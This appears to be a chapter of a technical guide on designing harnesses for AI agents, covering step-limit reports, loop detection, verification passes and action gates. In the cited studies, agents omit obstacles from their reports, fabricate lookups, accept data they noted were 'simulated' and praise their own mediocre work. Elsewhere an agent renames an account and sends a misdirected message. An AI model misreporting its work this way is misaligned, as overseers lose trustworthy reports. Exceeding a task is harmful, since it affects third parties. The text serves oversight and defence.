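When the ten-line loop from the first section reaches its limit, it returns only the words "budget spent", so the caller can't tell whether the task was finished, nearly finished or never started. A better design reserves a few steps for a report and a final check.

```
1  if STEP_LIMIT - steps <= RESERVE:
2      try: report = model(history + [WRAP_UP], tools=None)
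3      except ModelError: report = None
4      check = verify(task, environment)
5      return {"status": "limit reached", "check": check,
6              "report": report, "failed": failed_calls(log),
7              "changes": outside_changes(log)}
```

Line 2 prompts the model to describe its work, with the tools switched off so that it can't start anything new. If that call fails, line 3 leaves the report empty. Line 4 runs the verification pass even though the agent never said it was finished. The status remains "limit reached" whatever the result, but the caller can accept the work if the check passes. In the first section's invented example, this pass would have saved the working server that a false alarm had rejected on the last step.

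Switching off every tool suits an agent that only answers questions. An agent that changes things may need part of the reserve to clean up, for example by closing a connection or restoring a setting, and the builder can allow only the tools this requires. The size of the reserve should depend on how many steps the clean-up takes, which a test run can measure.

For a task like cloning a repository and starting its server, the returned record might look like this.

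| Item | Invented example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | limit reached after 80 steps | harness |
| Final check | no page on port 8182 | verifier |
| Partial work | repository cloned, program built | model, with file locations |
| Not done | server not running | model and verifier |
| Obstacles | configuration file missing; 14 start attempts failed | harness log |
| Outside changes | one message sent to a colleague | harness log |
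| Author of the report | model, with tools off | harness |
| Means of resuming | saved files and conversation | harness |

In the Alex Turner run, the list of outside changes would have let somebody correct the account name and the misdirected message.

The record should also mark an answer that the harness forced. The video agent ends every answer with the letter of its chosen option, so a program that reads only that line can't distinguish an answer supported by clear evidence from a guess made at the end of the budget. Because the harness switches off the tools, it can add this mark without relying on the model.

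### Answers that no agent wrote

A harness can also return an answer when the agent has produced none. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a line headed "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had produced.

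The people who labelled these runs were asked which agent caused each failure. For the 25 runs with a harness-made answer, they named the coordinator four times and another agent 21 times, most often the browsing agent. Someone using those labels to improve the system might rewrite the browsing agent's instructions when the actual problem was a rejected request. The collection contains only failed runs, so 26 in 58 isn't the system's crash rate. The collection would also omit any crashed run whose fallback answer happened to be correct.

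A crash therefore needs its own status, separate from "limit reached" and success, and the answer field should stay empty unless a model filled it. Recording crashes separately also improves the run-length calculation. A run that crashed at step 15 doesn't show whether the task needed 40 steps or 80, and counting it as a task the agent can never complete would make higher limits look worse than they are.

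### Reports that leave out obstacles

Even when the model writes a report, the report can omit what went wrong. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

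Asking for obstacles explicitly helps, but the instructions reduced omissions without eliminating them, so the reply alone isn't reliable. The harness already logs every failed call and error message, and it can attach these to the model's report. That wouldn't catch everything. If the agent replaces a missing file with invented data and its program then runs normally, the log may contain one early error followed by dozens of successful calls. Listing that error beside the report at least gives a reader something to ask about.

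The list also helps people decide whether to extend the budget. The run-length calculation estimates how much more running it takes, on average, to get another success, but a particular run may have a known obstacle. If the agent stopped because it lacked a password, another 80 steps are unlikely to help, but supplying the password may let it finish in five.

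## Spotting a loop before the limit and getting the agent out of it

A step limit ends a stuck run only after the run has used all its steps. The no-progress test in the ten-line loop can trigger sooner if the harness can detect looping from the history. This saves steps, but it helps complete the task only if the agent then takes a better approach.

### Four ways to recognise a loop

| Rule | Fires when | Loop it catches | Loop it misses | Useful work it would stop |
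|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | the agent repeats one tool call with the same arguments several times | a search repeated word for word | a search with one word changed each time | checking every minute whether a slow build has finished |
| Recurring states | the agent is about to repeat an action in a situation where it has already tried it twice | opening and closing the same microwave | a loop that leaves a new temporary file each round, so that no state recurs | refreshing a status page that looks the same until the build ends |
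| Alternating cycles | recent actions form a repeating sequence | clicking back and forth between two buttons | a cycle longer than the window | scrolling and clicking through a long list |
| No change in task state | nothing relevant to the task has changed for a set number of steps | rewording a question that the search engine can't answer | rewriting a file back and forth | reading forty files before the first edit |

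Loop detectors differ in how many identical calls they allow. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint, keeps the last 20, and catches a loop within three repetitions. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) detects a loop after five identical calls in a row, and any different call, such as reading the next page of a file, resets the count. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives a formula that flags a loop when any two fingerprints in a window match. Taken literally, the formula would flag an agent that runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again.

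Comparing results as well as calls avoids that mistake. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping only if the agent has made the same call before and received exactly the same result. In the paper's runs of the small model Qwen3-8B, 24.9% of steps were loops, and another 10.6% repeated a call but returned something new. A rule that compared only the calls would have flagged both groups, and about 30% of the steps it flagged would have been informative.

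The slow build remains a problem if every check returns "still running". A developer can replace the repeated checks with a tool that returns only when the build ends or a timeout expires. Otherwise, the status check must be exempt from the detector and have its own deadline.

A rule for recurring states has to define what counts as the same situation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, compare the agent's location, the objects it holds, the known condition of other objects and the available actions. They leave out the step number and the history, which change even in a loop. In one household game, the agent had to put a cool tomato in a microwave but had stored it there without cooling it. It examined the microwave, opened it, closed it, examined it again and then tried to examine it a third time. The state rule blocked the third attempt because the agent had already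 examined the closed microwave twice. A rule that waits for five identical calls in a row would not yet have fired, because only the last two calls were identical.

*CANDID* (2026) describes a two-stage loop check for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. The first stage searches at least the last eight actions for cycles, using only a coarse description of each action. If it finds one, the model uses the screenshot and recent actions to judge whether the run is making progress. This second stage could avoid treating an agent as stuck when it is repeating actions to work through a long list.

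Widening the rules to catch near-repeats can also flag useful work. In Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history, tasks containing nearly identical calls were more likely to succeed than tasks without them. Much of that repetition was probably ordinary exploration.

### How well repetition predicts failure

In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs of a coding agent and found that 45 had an error message that appeared more than once. These included 36 of the 50 successful runs, so nine of the ten failures also had a repeat. A harness that ended runs at the first repeat would have caught those nine failures but also stopped 36 runs that went on to succeed.

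Repetition predicted failure much more strongly in Yu and colleagues' experiment. In a navigation game called MapReader, their basic agent solved all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action a third time in the same situation, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. Their rule is stricter than waiting for one repeated error, and the game is simpler than a code repository. A builder can find out which case is closer to their own agent's by running a detector over old logs and counting how many successful runs it would have interrupted.

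When a rule in Li and colleagues' controller detects repetition, a model checks a summary of the recent actions to determine whether the agent is stuck. The first time the model confidently concludes that it is, the controller sends a message asking the agent to try another approach. If the pattern returns and the model reaches the same verdict again, the controller ends the run. Even if the model repeatedly allows the run to continue, a separate rule can end it when it is very long and shows several signs of stalling at once.

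### What happened in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) studied what agents do once they have gone wrong. They used 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, with some programming. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each log in full and recorded where the fatal error entered, how it spread, and what could have caught it. The study has no human annotations of the same fields to compare with Claude's. As a partial check, the researchers compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step human labellers had called decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 52 of 88 runs.

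Errors typically occurred early, 18% of the way through the run. Forty were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 25 were fabrications (such as reporting a lookup that never happened), and ten came from misreading or dropping an observation. Claude labelled 33 runs with step repetition. Of these, 17 began with a wrong decision, seven with a fabrication and six with a misread or dropped observation. Detecting a loop therefore does little to identify what needs correcting.

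In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on the evidence even though at least one had received it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or other faulty state behind the error, though four removed part of it. This is partly because the sample includes only failed runs. A run in which a new plan fixed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out.

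Claude also judged which controls "would have reached" each error, meaning they could have detected it and acted on the affected part of the system.

| Control | Would have reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 70 runs (74%) | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
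| Rule for stalls and stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy enforced during the run | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Keeping data and instructions separate | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

These figures come from judgements about logs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so the 74% doesn't mean a judge would have saved 70 runs. The agents often had the evidence and didn't act on it, and a judge could do the same.

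Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The table's figure for checkpoints is much lower than 35, probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors by itself.

Magentic-One's coordinating agent keeps a progress record that can flag loops. In the study, when the record flagged a loop, the coordinator typically wrote a plan that changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, which then returned in another form.

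### A new plan with the old belief

In an invented example, an agent has to make a server listen on port 8182. It believes that the file `settings.yaml` sets the port.

| Step | Action | Last line of the server's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set the port in `settings.yaml` and restart | "loaded start.conf, listening on 8080" |
| 2 | restart | the same |
| 3 | restart | the same |
| – | *the detector fires, and the harness tells the agent to try another approach* | |
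| 4 | write `settings.yaml` afresh and restart | the same |
| 5 | change the file's permissions and restart | the same |
| 6 | reinstall the server and restart | the same |

The agent has followed the instruction, since steps 4 to 6 are all different. A detector that compares calls would now classify the run as healthy. But in each new step the agent still assumes that `settings.yaml` sets the port, even though a different file has appeared in the log since step 1.

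A better message after step 3 would quote the repeated log line and ask the agent to name the assumption behind all its attempts, any evidence against it, and a quick check that could disprove it.

| Item | Agent's answer |
|---|---|
| Shared belief | `settings.yaml` sets the port |
| Evidence against it | the log says the server loaded `start.conf` |
| Check | search `start.conf` for "port", which finds "port = 8080" |
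| Revised belief | `start.conf` sets the port |
| Next action | change it there and restart, after which the log says "listening on 8182" |

The agent also has to delete the old belief from its plan and notes, or a later summary may bring it back. It should then undo its unnecessary change to `settings.yaml`.

### Reminders, blocks and early stops

Reminding the agent that it is repeating itself often changes what it does next. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) compared four kinds of assistance with no assistance in 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. Depending on the setting, the agent made a substantive change after 61.6–90.9% of valid warnings about unproductive sequences, and short reminders had the highest overall response rate. Yet the share of bugs fixed stayed close to the rate without help, which would make sense if many agents changed their actions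 but not their diagnosis.

Reminders work better when the agent has finished its task and only needs to stop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing genetic data whose model tended to repeat a tool call after finishing its task. A message forcing it to write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two ran until they hit the call limit.

Chen and colleagues compared several responses on 300 programming-based tasks, using Qwen3-8B and a harness that summarised the history whenever it grew too long.

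| Response to a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 13.08 | 21,600 |
| Remind the model | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| Have the model criticise its own work | 24.3% | 14.62 | 24,100 |
| Refuse the repeated call and return the earlier result | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |

Ending stuck runs saved 13% of the steps, but the share of tasks solved fell by 3.4 points, or about ten tasks. Each response was run only once, so chance could explain a difference of that size, although some of the stopped runs might well have recovered if allowed to continue. Refusing repeated calls didn't make the model less likely to propose them. It did so in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. The poor result for self-criticism is also a reason for caution about the belief-revising message above, which nobody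 has tested in that form and a small model may not be able to use.

### Restarting, or asking a person

Restarting with a clean context removes a false assumption, but it also removes the record of what failed. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. A restarted agent should therefore receive the original task, facts confirmed by the environment, and the failed attempts with their results, but not the old plan. A weak model may still loop with this information, since Qwen3-8B looped in 62.7% of tasks even when its summaries listed the actions it had tried.

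The restart also has to use the user's own wording of the task. In ten of the 95 failed runs, the error began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. Restarting the team from that version would repeat the error.

A person can settle an ambiguity that retrying won't resolve. The request for help should state the repeated action, its result and any evidence the agent hasn't explained. A request for a general review may produce little. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. The harness should also pause the run until the person replies, so that the agent doesn't use its budget to announce that it is waiting, as happened in the Alex Turner run.

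### Handing control briefly to another model

In a November 2026 experiment, Yu and colleagues tested handing control to a language model when the default agent looped. The default agent was Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. If Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same situation, the harness blocked it and let the language model choose the next two actions. Control then returned to Jev, and a later loop could trigger another handover.

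In the microwave game, the language model opened the microwave and took out the tomato. Jev then resumed and finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev was still going at the 100-step limit.

The researchers tried seven language models on 134 household tasks, 100 navigation tasks and 100 cooking games.

| Who chooses the actions | Household | Navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
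| Jev, using its next-best choice when it repeats itself | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with brief handovers (mean of seven models) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout (mean of seven) | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Compared with using the language model throughout, handovers cut the average cost by 71%, 31% and 46% on the three sets of tasks.

Replacing repeated actions with Jev's next-best choice almost eliminated the repetition. On the navigation tasks, actions beyond the two permitted repeats fell from 5,462 to 42, but Jev still solved only 62% of the tasks. With handovers to one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 282 such actions remained and the agent solved 97%. The improvement came from better next actions, which less repetition alone didn't guarantee.

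The timing of the help probably mattered too. With GLM-5.3 as the helper, the agent solved 99% of the navigation tasks when loops triggered the handovers, but 74% when GLM-5.3 took about the same number of actions at random moments. The random handovers lasted one action and the loop-triggered ones up to two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Detecting a loop doesn't help once an agent has taken an irreversible action that loses the game. In the cooking games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games on its own but only 83 when it shared control with Jev, and Jev took such an action in all 17 losses. The helpers were also much better planners than Jev and could do most of these tasks alone, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same gain from switching between two equally capable models, especially if the second inherits the first one's mistaken plan.

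### Training agents not to loop

Chen and colleagues trained an agent on its own loops. Each training example pairs a looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and the model learns to prefer the second. The method needs no correct answers or human labels. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen3-8B's tasks that contained a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67.

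The share of tasks solved barely rose, from 25.1% to 25.9%. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model declared itself finished 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. Much of what it learned was apparently to give up sooner on tasks it would have failed anyway. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted a small amount from the reward whenever a step produced an observation the agent had already seen. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, again on household tasks. The model completed 94.0% of the tasks, and 11.53% of its actions were repetitive, compared with 45.31% for a model trained by an earlier method. They also trained two agents for a shorter time, identical except that only one received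 the penalty. In unfamiliar rooms, that agent repeated observations in 36.6% of steps, compared with 61.8% for the other.

On simulated shopping tasks, repetition fell only from 43.25% to 40.83%. The penalty could also lead agents to develop bad habits on tasks that require waiting, because an agent that checks a slow build loses reward each time it reads "still running".

### Whether detection does more than a limit

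Detecting a loop can help an agent succeed in runs where changing the step limit would not. In the navigation game, 61 of Jev's 100 runs entered a loop and used all 100 steps. A lower limit would have ended those runs sooner, and a higher one would probably have led to more repetition. Handing looping runs to a helper raised the success rate from 39% to 99%, but the helper had to be able to plan a way out. When the harness only reminded the agent or ended the run, detection saved some steps but raised the success rate little or not at all.

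For capable coding agents, the evidence is less direct. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports that one model solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43, when the harness responded to stalled work. But the new harness also shortened old tool results in a very small context window, which may account for most of the gain. Li and colleagues' controller reduced average costs by 18.4–30.9% with similar success rates, but it also removed unused tools and gave the agent notes from earlier tasks.

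A builder still needs the hard limit to stop loops that no rule detects and agents that ignore the intervention. If the budget allows only one intervention before that limit, the best one is probably to have the agent or a stronger model check the belief behind the repeated attempts. A warning not to repeat the last action takes less compute, but in the port example it led to three more failed restarts.

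## Designing the verification pass

The ten-line loop calls `verify` once, when the agent declares it has finished, and doesn't specify what happens inside the call. The builder must decide when the check runs, what information the verifier gets, how it tests the work and what it reports.

### When the check runs

A single check at the end takes the least compute and covers the whole result. But it comes too late to prevent a mistaken payment or file deletion, and it never runs if the agent never finishes. A check before each action that is hard to undo can prevent the damage, but it covers only one action at a time. Five hotel bookings might each pass even though the trip has a sixth night. A check when the agent hands off its work or its user to somebody else keeps the next person from building on an error.

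An agent that changes things outside its workspace probably needs both an early check and a final one. In the Alex Turner run, the agent could have checked before each account change whether the task called for renaming anybody.

### A gate before risky actions

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes a gate called JevAct and tests it mainly on customer-service agents. The gate checks write calls, which change something such as a booking, and hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the user to a human or says that nothing more can be done. It lets other messages through unchecked.

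Before the agent runs, a language model reads the company's policy and writes checks for each write tool. These consist of yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that works out facts such as baggage allowances from earlier tool results. For the airline policy, the model wrote 86 questions covering six tools. One is whether the user actually requested a cancellation or only asked about it. For hand-offs, the model writes a checklist of troubleshooting steps, with the instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out if nobody has discussed it. Without that instruction, the step "enable roaming" looked settled even though nobody had asked whether the user was travelling.

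The gate then works as follows.

1. The agent proposes a message.
2. If the message contains a write call or a hand-off, the harness holds it for checking.
3. For a write call, the code searches the records for violations, and a separate model called Kev answers the questions from the conversation. Kev returns probabilities, and an answer counts as "no" only if it gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. For a hand-off, Kev looks for required steps that are still open.
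4. If the proposal passes, the harness executes it. Otherwise the harness discards it, without executing or storing it, and the agent proposes again with temporary feedback about the problem.
5. The agent gets two revisions for a write call and one for a hand-off. The harness executes the last revision without checking it.

The researchers ran each agent model three times on every task, with and without the gate.

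| Tasks | Models tested | Models that solved more tasks in all three runs | Mean change, solved in all three runs | Mean change, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 telecom support tasks | 8 | 8 | +16.9 points | +16.0 points |
| 50 airline tasks | 6 | 4 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| 800 function-calling tasks | 9 | 9 | +3.2 | +0.5 |

The telecom result depended on which model played the customer. With a different model, the share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4).

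Ordinary code accounted for much of the benefit on the airline tasks. In single runs with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 50% to 72% with the full gate, to 68% with the code alone and to 57% with Kev's questions alone. Flagging every write call once left success at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, random flags and the real gate both raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, so that agent apparently benefited from a second attempt rather than from the gate's verdict.

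The researchers also replayed 260 airline write calls that they had already labelled right or wrong. Kev's questions flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 right ones. Forty-two of the wrong calls violated nothing the questions check for, because the questions encode the airline's policy rather than the customer's request, and booking the wrong flight may not break that policy.

### When the revisions run out

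The gate executes the last revision unchecked, so a faulty check can't block the agent forever, and the gate adds at most two model calls per write. But an agent that proposes the same forbidden cancellation three times will get it through. After the second flag, the feedback includes an instruction to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again, but nothing enforces this. The gate only makes the agent reconsider, so it can't replace a permission system.

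Suppose an agent makes 1,000 write calls, 50 of them wrong, and resubmits every flagged call unchanged. At the error rates from the replay, Kev's questions would flag about 16 wrong calls and 12 right ones. JevAct's rule would execute all 28, while holding them for a person would stop the 16 errors but delay 12 legitimate requests. For refunds or deletions, 28 reviews per thousand calls seems a modest burden. For a setting that the user can change back, letting the calls through may be better. Letting a hand-off through is also easier to defend when the user reaches a human who can continue the work.

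Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a grader that checks a hosted agent's result and returns it for revision if it fails. The limit is three rounds by default and can be set as high as 20. If the result still fails, the run ends with the label "max_iterations_reached" instead of "satisfied", so the caller can tell that the grader never approved it. The equivalent for a payment that never passes its check is to leave it unsent.

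### Fixing the criteria before the work starts

If a verifier infers the acceptance criteria from the result, it is likely to find that the result meets them. Suppose a task requires a program that reads three file formats, but the agent delivers a program that reads only one and passes its tests. A verifier that starts from the program and its tests may conclude that the task was to read only that format.

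Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, prevent this by giving the model only the task statement and a description of the starting state when it writes the criteria. The model sees nothing that the agent has produced, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". *Veritas* (2026) also generates its verifiers from the task statement and the starting state.

One of Sun and colleagues' cases shows the benefit of working from the task's wording. The task required a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector, and it stated an equation that they had to satisfy. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and the agent's program passed. The verifier checked the equation on 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer didn't satisfy it. That matrix mixed entries of about 10²³ with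 entries below 1. Few users would need such a matrix, but the task hadn't excluded it.

Criteria written in advance don't help if the verifier takes the expected answer from the agent. In one task, the agent had to find the document ranked fifth by similarity to a query. The verifier correctly required the fifth document, but then compared the answer with the agent's recorded ranking. The ranking was wrong, so the verifier accepted a wrong result. A stronger model in the same system withheld approval. But both models accepted a wrongly repaired database after checking its contents against the agent's own repair.

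Criteria can also be too strict. Both models rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported `sys`, a standard part of Python, when the task named only three other libraries. Sun and colleagues use a separate model call to look for a wrong result that would meet the criteria and a correct result that wouldn't. A builder can also do this by hand. In the first section's invented example, this check would have shown that the page test could pass another project's server and fail a slow but correct one.

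*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web pages, has a useful format for criteria. Each criterion specifies the starting conditions, the actions to take, the expected observation and the evidence that counts. The benchmark fixes the criteria before any agent starts building.

### What the verifier sees

A verifier needs different information for different questions.

| Question | Information needed |
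|---|---|
| Does the result meet the request? | the request, the criteria and the finished work |
| Did the agent change anything else? | the state before and after, or a log of outside changes |
| Did it follow instructions about how to work? | the record of actions and tool results |
| Is its final message accurate? | the message and the facts it describes |

*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use online services, separates its checks similarly. One verifier checks changes to the database, another the final message, and a third whether the agent followed instructions. Only the third uses the record of the run. An attempt must pass every check that applies to it.

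A verifier judging an agent's process needs the details of what happened. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed verifiers the same runs with and without some of the steps. When a single summary action replaced several steps, 31.0% of previously correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared, compared with 30.9% when the steps were hidden inside delegated work and 20.3% when earlier history was missing. Restoring the steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Some of that recovery was probably chance, because in a smaller test, asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 23–33%. In that test, restoring only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34–54%, and restoring the full record recovered 74–83%. A harness that shortens the agent's history should therefore keep the original for the verifier.

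The verifier can work from a record that omits the agent's reasoning. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the verifier for a screen-using agent receives a summary of the agent's actions and observations, with the agent's plans and explanations removed, and then investigates with its own tools. This lets the verifier judge what the agent did without first reading the agent's argument that it was right.

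### Reading, re-deriving and running

Reading the agent's logs is the fastest way to check its work, but the verifier then depends on what the agent recorded. Sun and colleagues compared reading with testing on 36 programming tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some right and some wrong. With the same model, a verifier that read the logs chose a correct attempt on 24 tasks, and one that also tested the finished work did so on 30. Ties counted as successes if they included a correct attempt, which may have favoured the second verifier because its few levels of verdict made ties more likely. The second verifier took tens of minutes per attempt, whereas each comparison of logs took seconds.

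The researchers then let an agent use the verifier while it worked. It solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems (up from 8), 73 of 87 terminal tasks (up from 63), and 45 of 50 security tasks (up from 37). Overall, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the researchers ran each task only once per condition. On the mathematics and terminal tasks, the harness also sent the agent back up to three times if it tried to stop without approval, so extra work may explain part of the gain.

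Running a program isn't always the best way to check an answer. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier found the error by deriving the result algebraically.

Sometimes none of these methods is available. The testing verifier failed on two of the 36 tasks because it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that wouldn't run in its sandbox. In such cases, the verifier should report that the result is inconclusive.

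### What the verifier returns

A verifier's report is more useful than a bare "reject" if it includes the criterion that failed, the location of the fault and the evidence, preferably a command or input that reproduces the failure. The agent can then repair the fault, and a person can check whether the verifier was right.

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's grader, warns that graders approve everything by default. A grader told to check that a report covers electricity charges can approve any paragraph on the subject, but if the criteria require a figure in dollars per kilowatt, it has to find one. In the guide's example, an agent wrote a brief on car-charging stations, and the criteria required the figure for an operator's loss to come from an official quarterly or annual report. The grader rejected a news article as the source, and then a press release filed with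 the regulator. The third version passed after 13 minutes.

Requiring evidence can also leave more runs without a verdict, though a missing verdict is usually safer than a false pass. When Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced several steps with one summary action, verifiers that answered directly turned 15.8% of their previously correct verdicts into wrong ones and gave no verdict in 0.7% of cases. Verifiers that had to identify their evidence gave wrong verdicts in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The comparison is approximate because the two groups started from different sets of correct verdicts.

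Sun and colleagues leave the overall verdict to ordinary code. The models propose checks, run them and review the evidence, but no model can approve the result. A crashed or unavailable check never counts as a pass, and a rejection requires conclusive evidence.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a harness that combines many of these choices to build web applications. The article is a developer's case report based on a few demonstrations, not a controlled trial.

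Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with testable results. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but making it stricter was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

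The harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, leaving out technical details because a mistake there would spread through the build. A generator then builds one feature at a time. Before each feature, it proposes what it will build and how to test it, and an evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, add that the evaluator challenges weak tests and missing edge cases. The agreement for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. This method relies on a demanding evaluator, because the generator helps write the criteria and could propose tests that are easy to pass.

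The evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would. If the work falls below the threshold on any criterion, the evaluator returns it with detailed feedback. In the level editor, it found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. It also found that a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server parsed "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the reordering code had passed its unit tests.

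Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but then generated reasons to approve the work anyway, and their tests were superficial. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disputed, and changed the evaluator's instructions. After several rounds of these changes, the evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features. The report gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell how many faults the tuned evaluator missed.

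For the main comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and its game didn't respond to the controls. The harness took six hours and $200 and produced a playable game, though a wall blocked the player's progress. The comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the single agent also had no planner and spent far less.

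With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature stages and ran the evaluator only after each complete build. Building a music program this way took just under four hours.

| Work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | $0.46 | under 1% |
| First build | $71.08 | 57% |
| Three evaluations | $10.39 | 8% |
| Two rounds of further building | $42.77 | 34% |
| Total | $124.70 | |

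The evaluations were cheap, but the work they prompted cost four times as much, and a step budget has to allow for both. The first evaluation found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button captured no sound. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, which listeners judged poor. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably alone.

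### A specimen prompt

The following untested prompt is for the earlier example of cloning a repository and starting its server. The harness fills in the parts in braces.

```
 1  Check whether an agent has carried out this request: {request}
 2  Use only these criteria, which we fixed before the work began:
 3  A. {folder} contains the repository {address} at commit {commit}.
 4  B. After a restart, port 8182 returns a normal page within 60 seconds.
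 5  C. The program serving that page is a build of that commit.
 6  D. The attached log shows no outside change that the request didn't need.
 7  Test A to C on the machine. The agent's notes and tests are not proof.
 8  You may restart the server. Change nothing else and repair nothing.
 9  For each criterion, answer PASS, FAIL or CANNOT TELL, and give the
    command you ran and its output, or the log entry you relied on.
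10  For each FAIL, give the location of the fault and a way to reproduce it.
11  Ignore style and possible improvements. Give no overall verdict.
```

Line 1 repeats the user's own words because an agent's summary may have changed the task. Line 2 keeps the verifier from adjusting the criteria to fit the result.

Line 3 names an exact version so an outdated copy fails. Line 4 allows for a slow start because the ten-second limit in the original example caused a false alarm. Line 5 catches a page from a different project or an old build, the two errors the original check missed. Line 6 covers side effects such as the renamed account in the Alex Turner run. The log comes from the harness, not the agent.

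Line 7 requires direct tests and rules out the circular check that accepted the wrong document. It leaves the choice of commands to the verifier, because a prescribed command may not be available. Line 8 permits a restart, the one action that criterion B requires. A restart could harm a live service, so the verifier should work on a copy. The ban on repairs keeps the verifier from changing the work it is judging.

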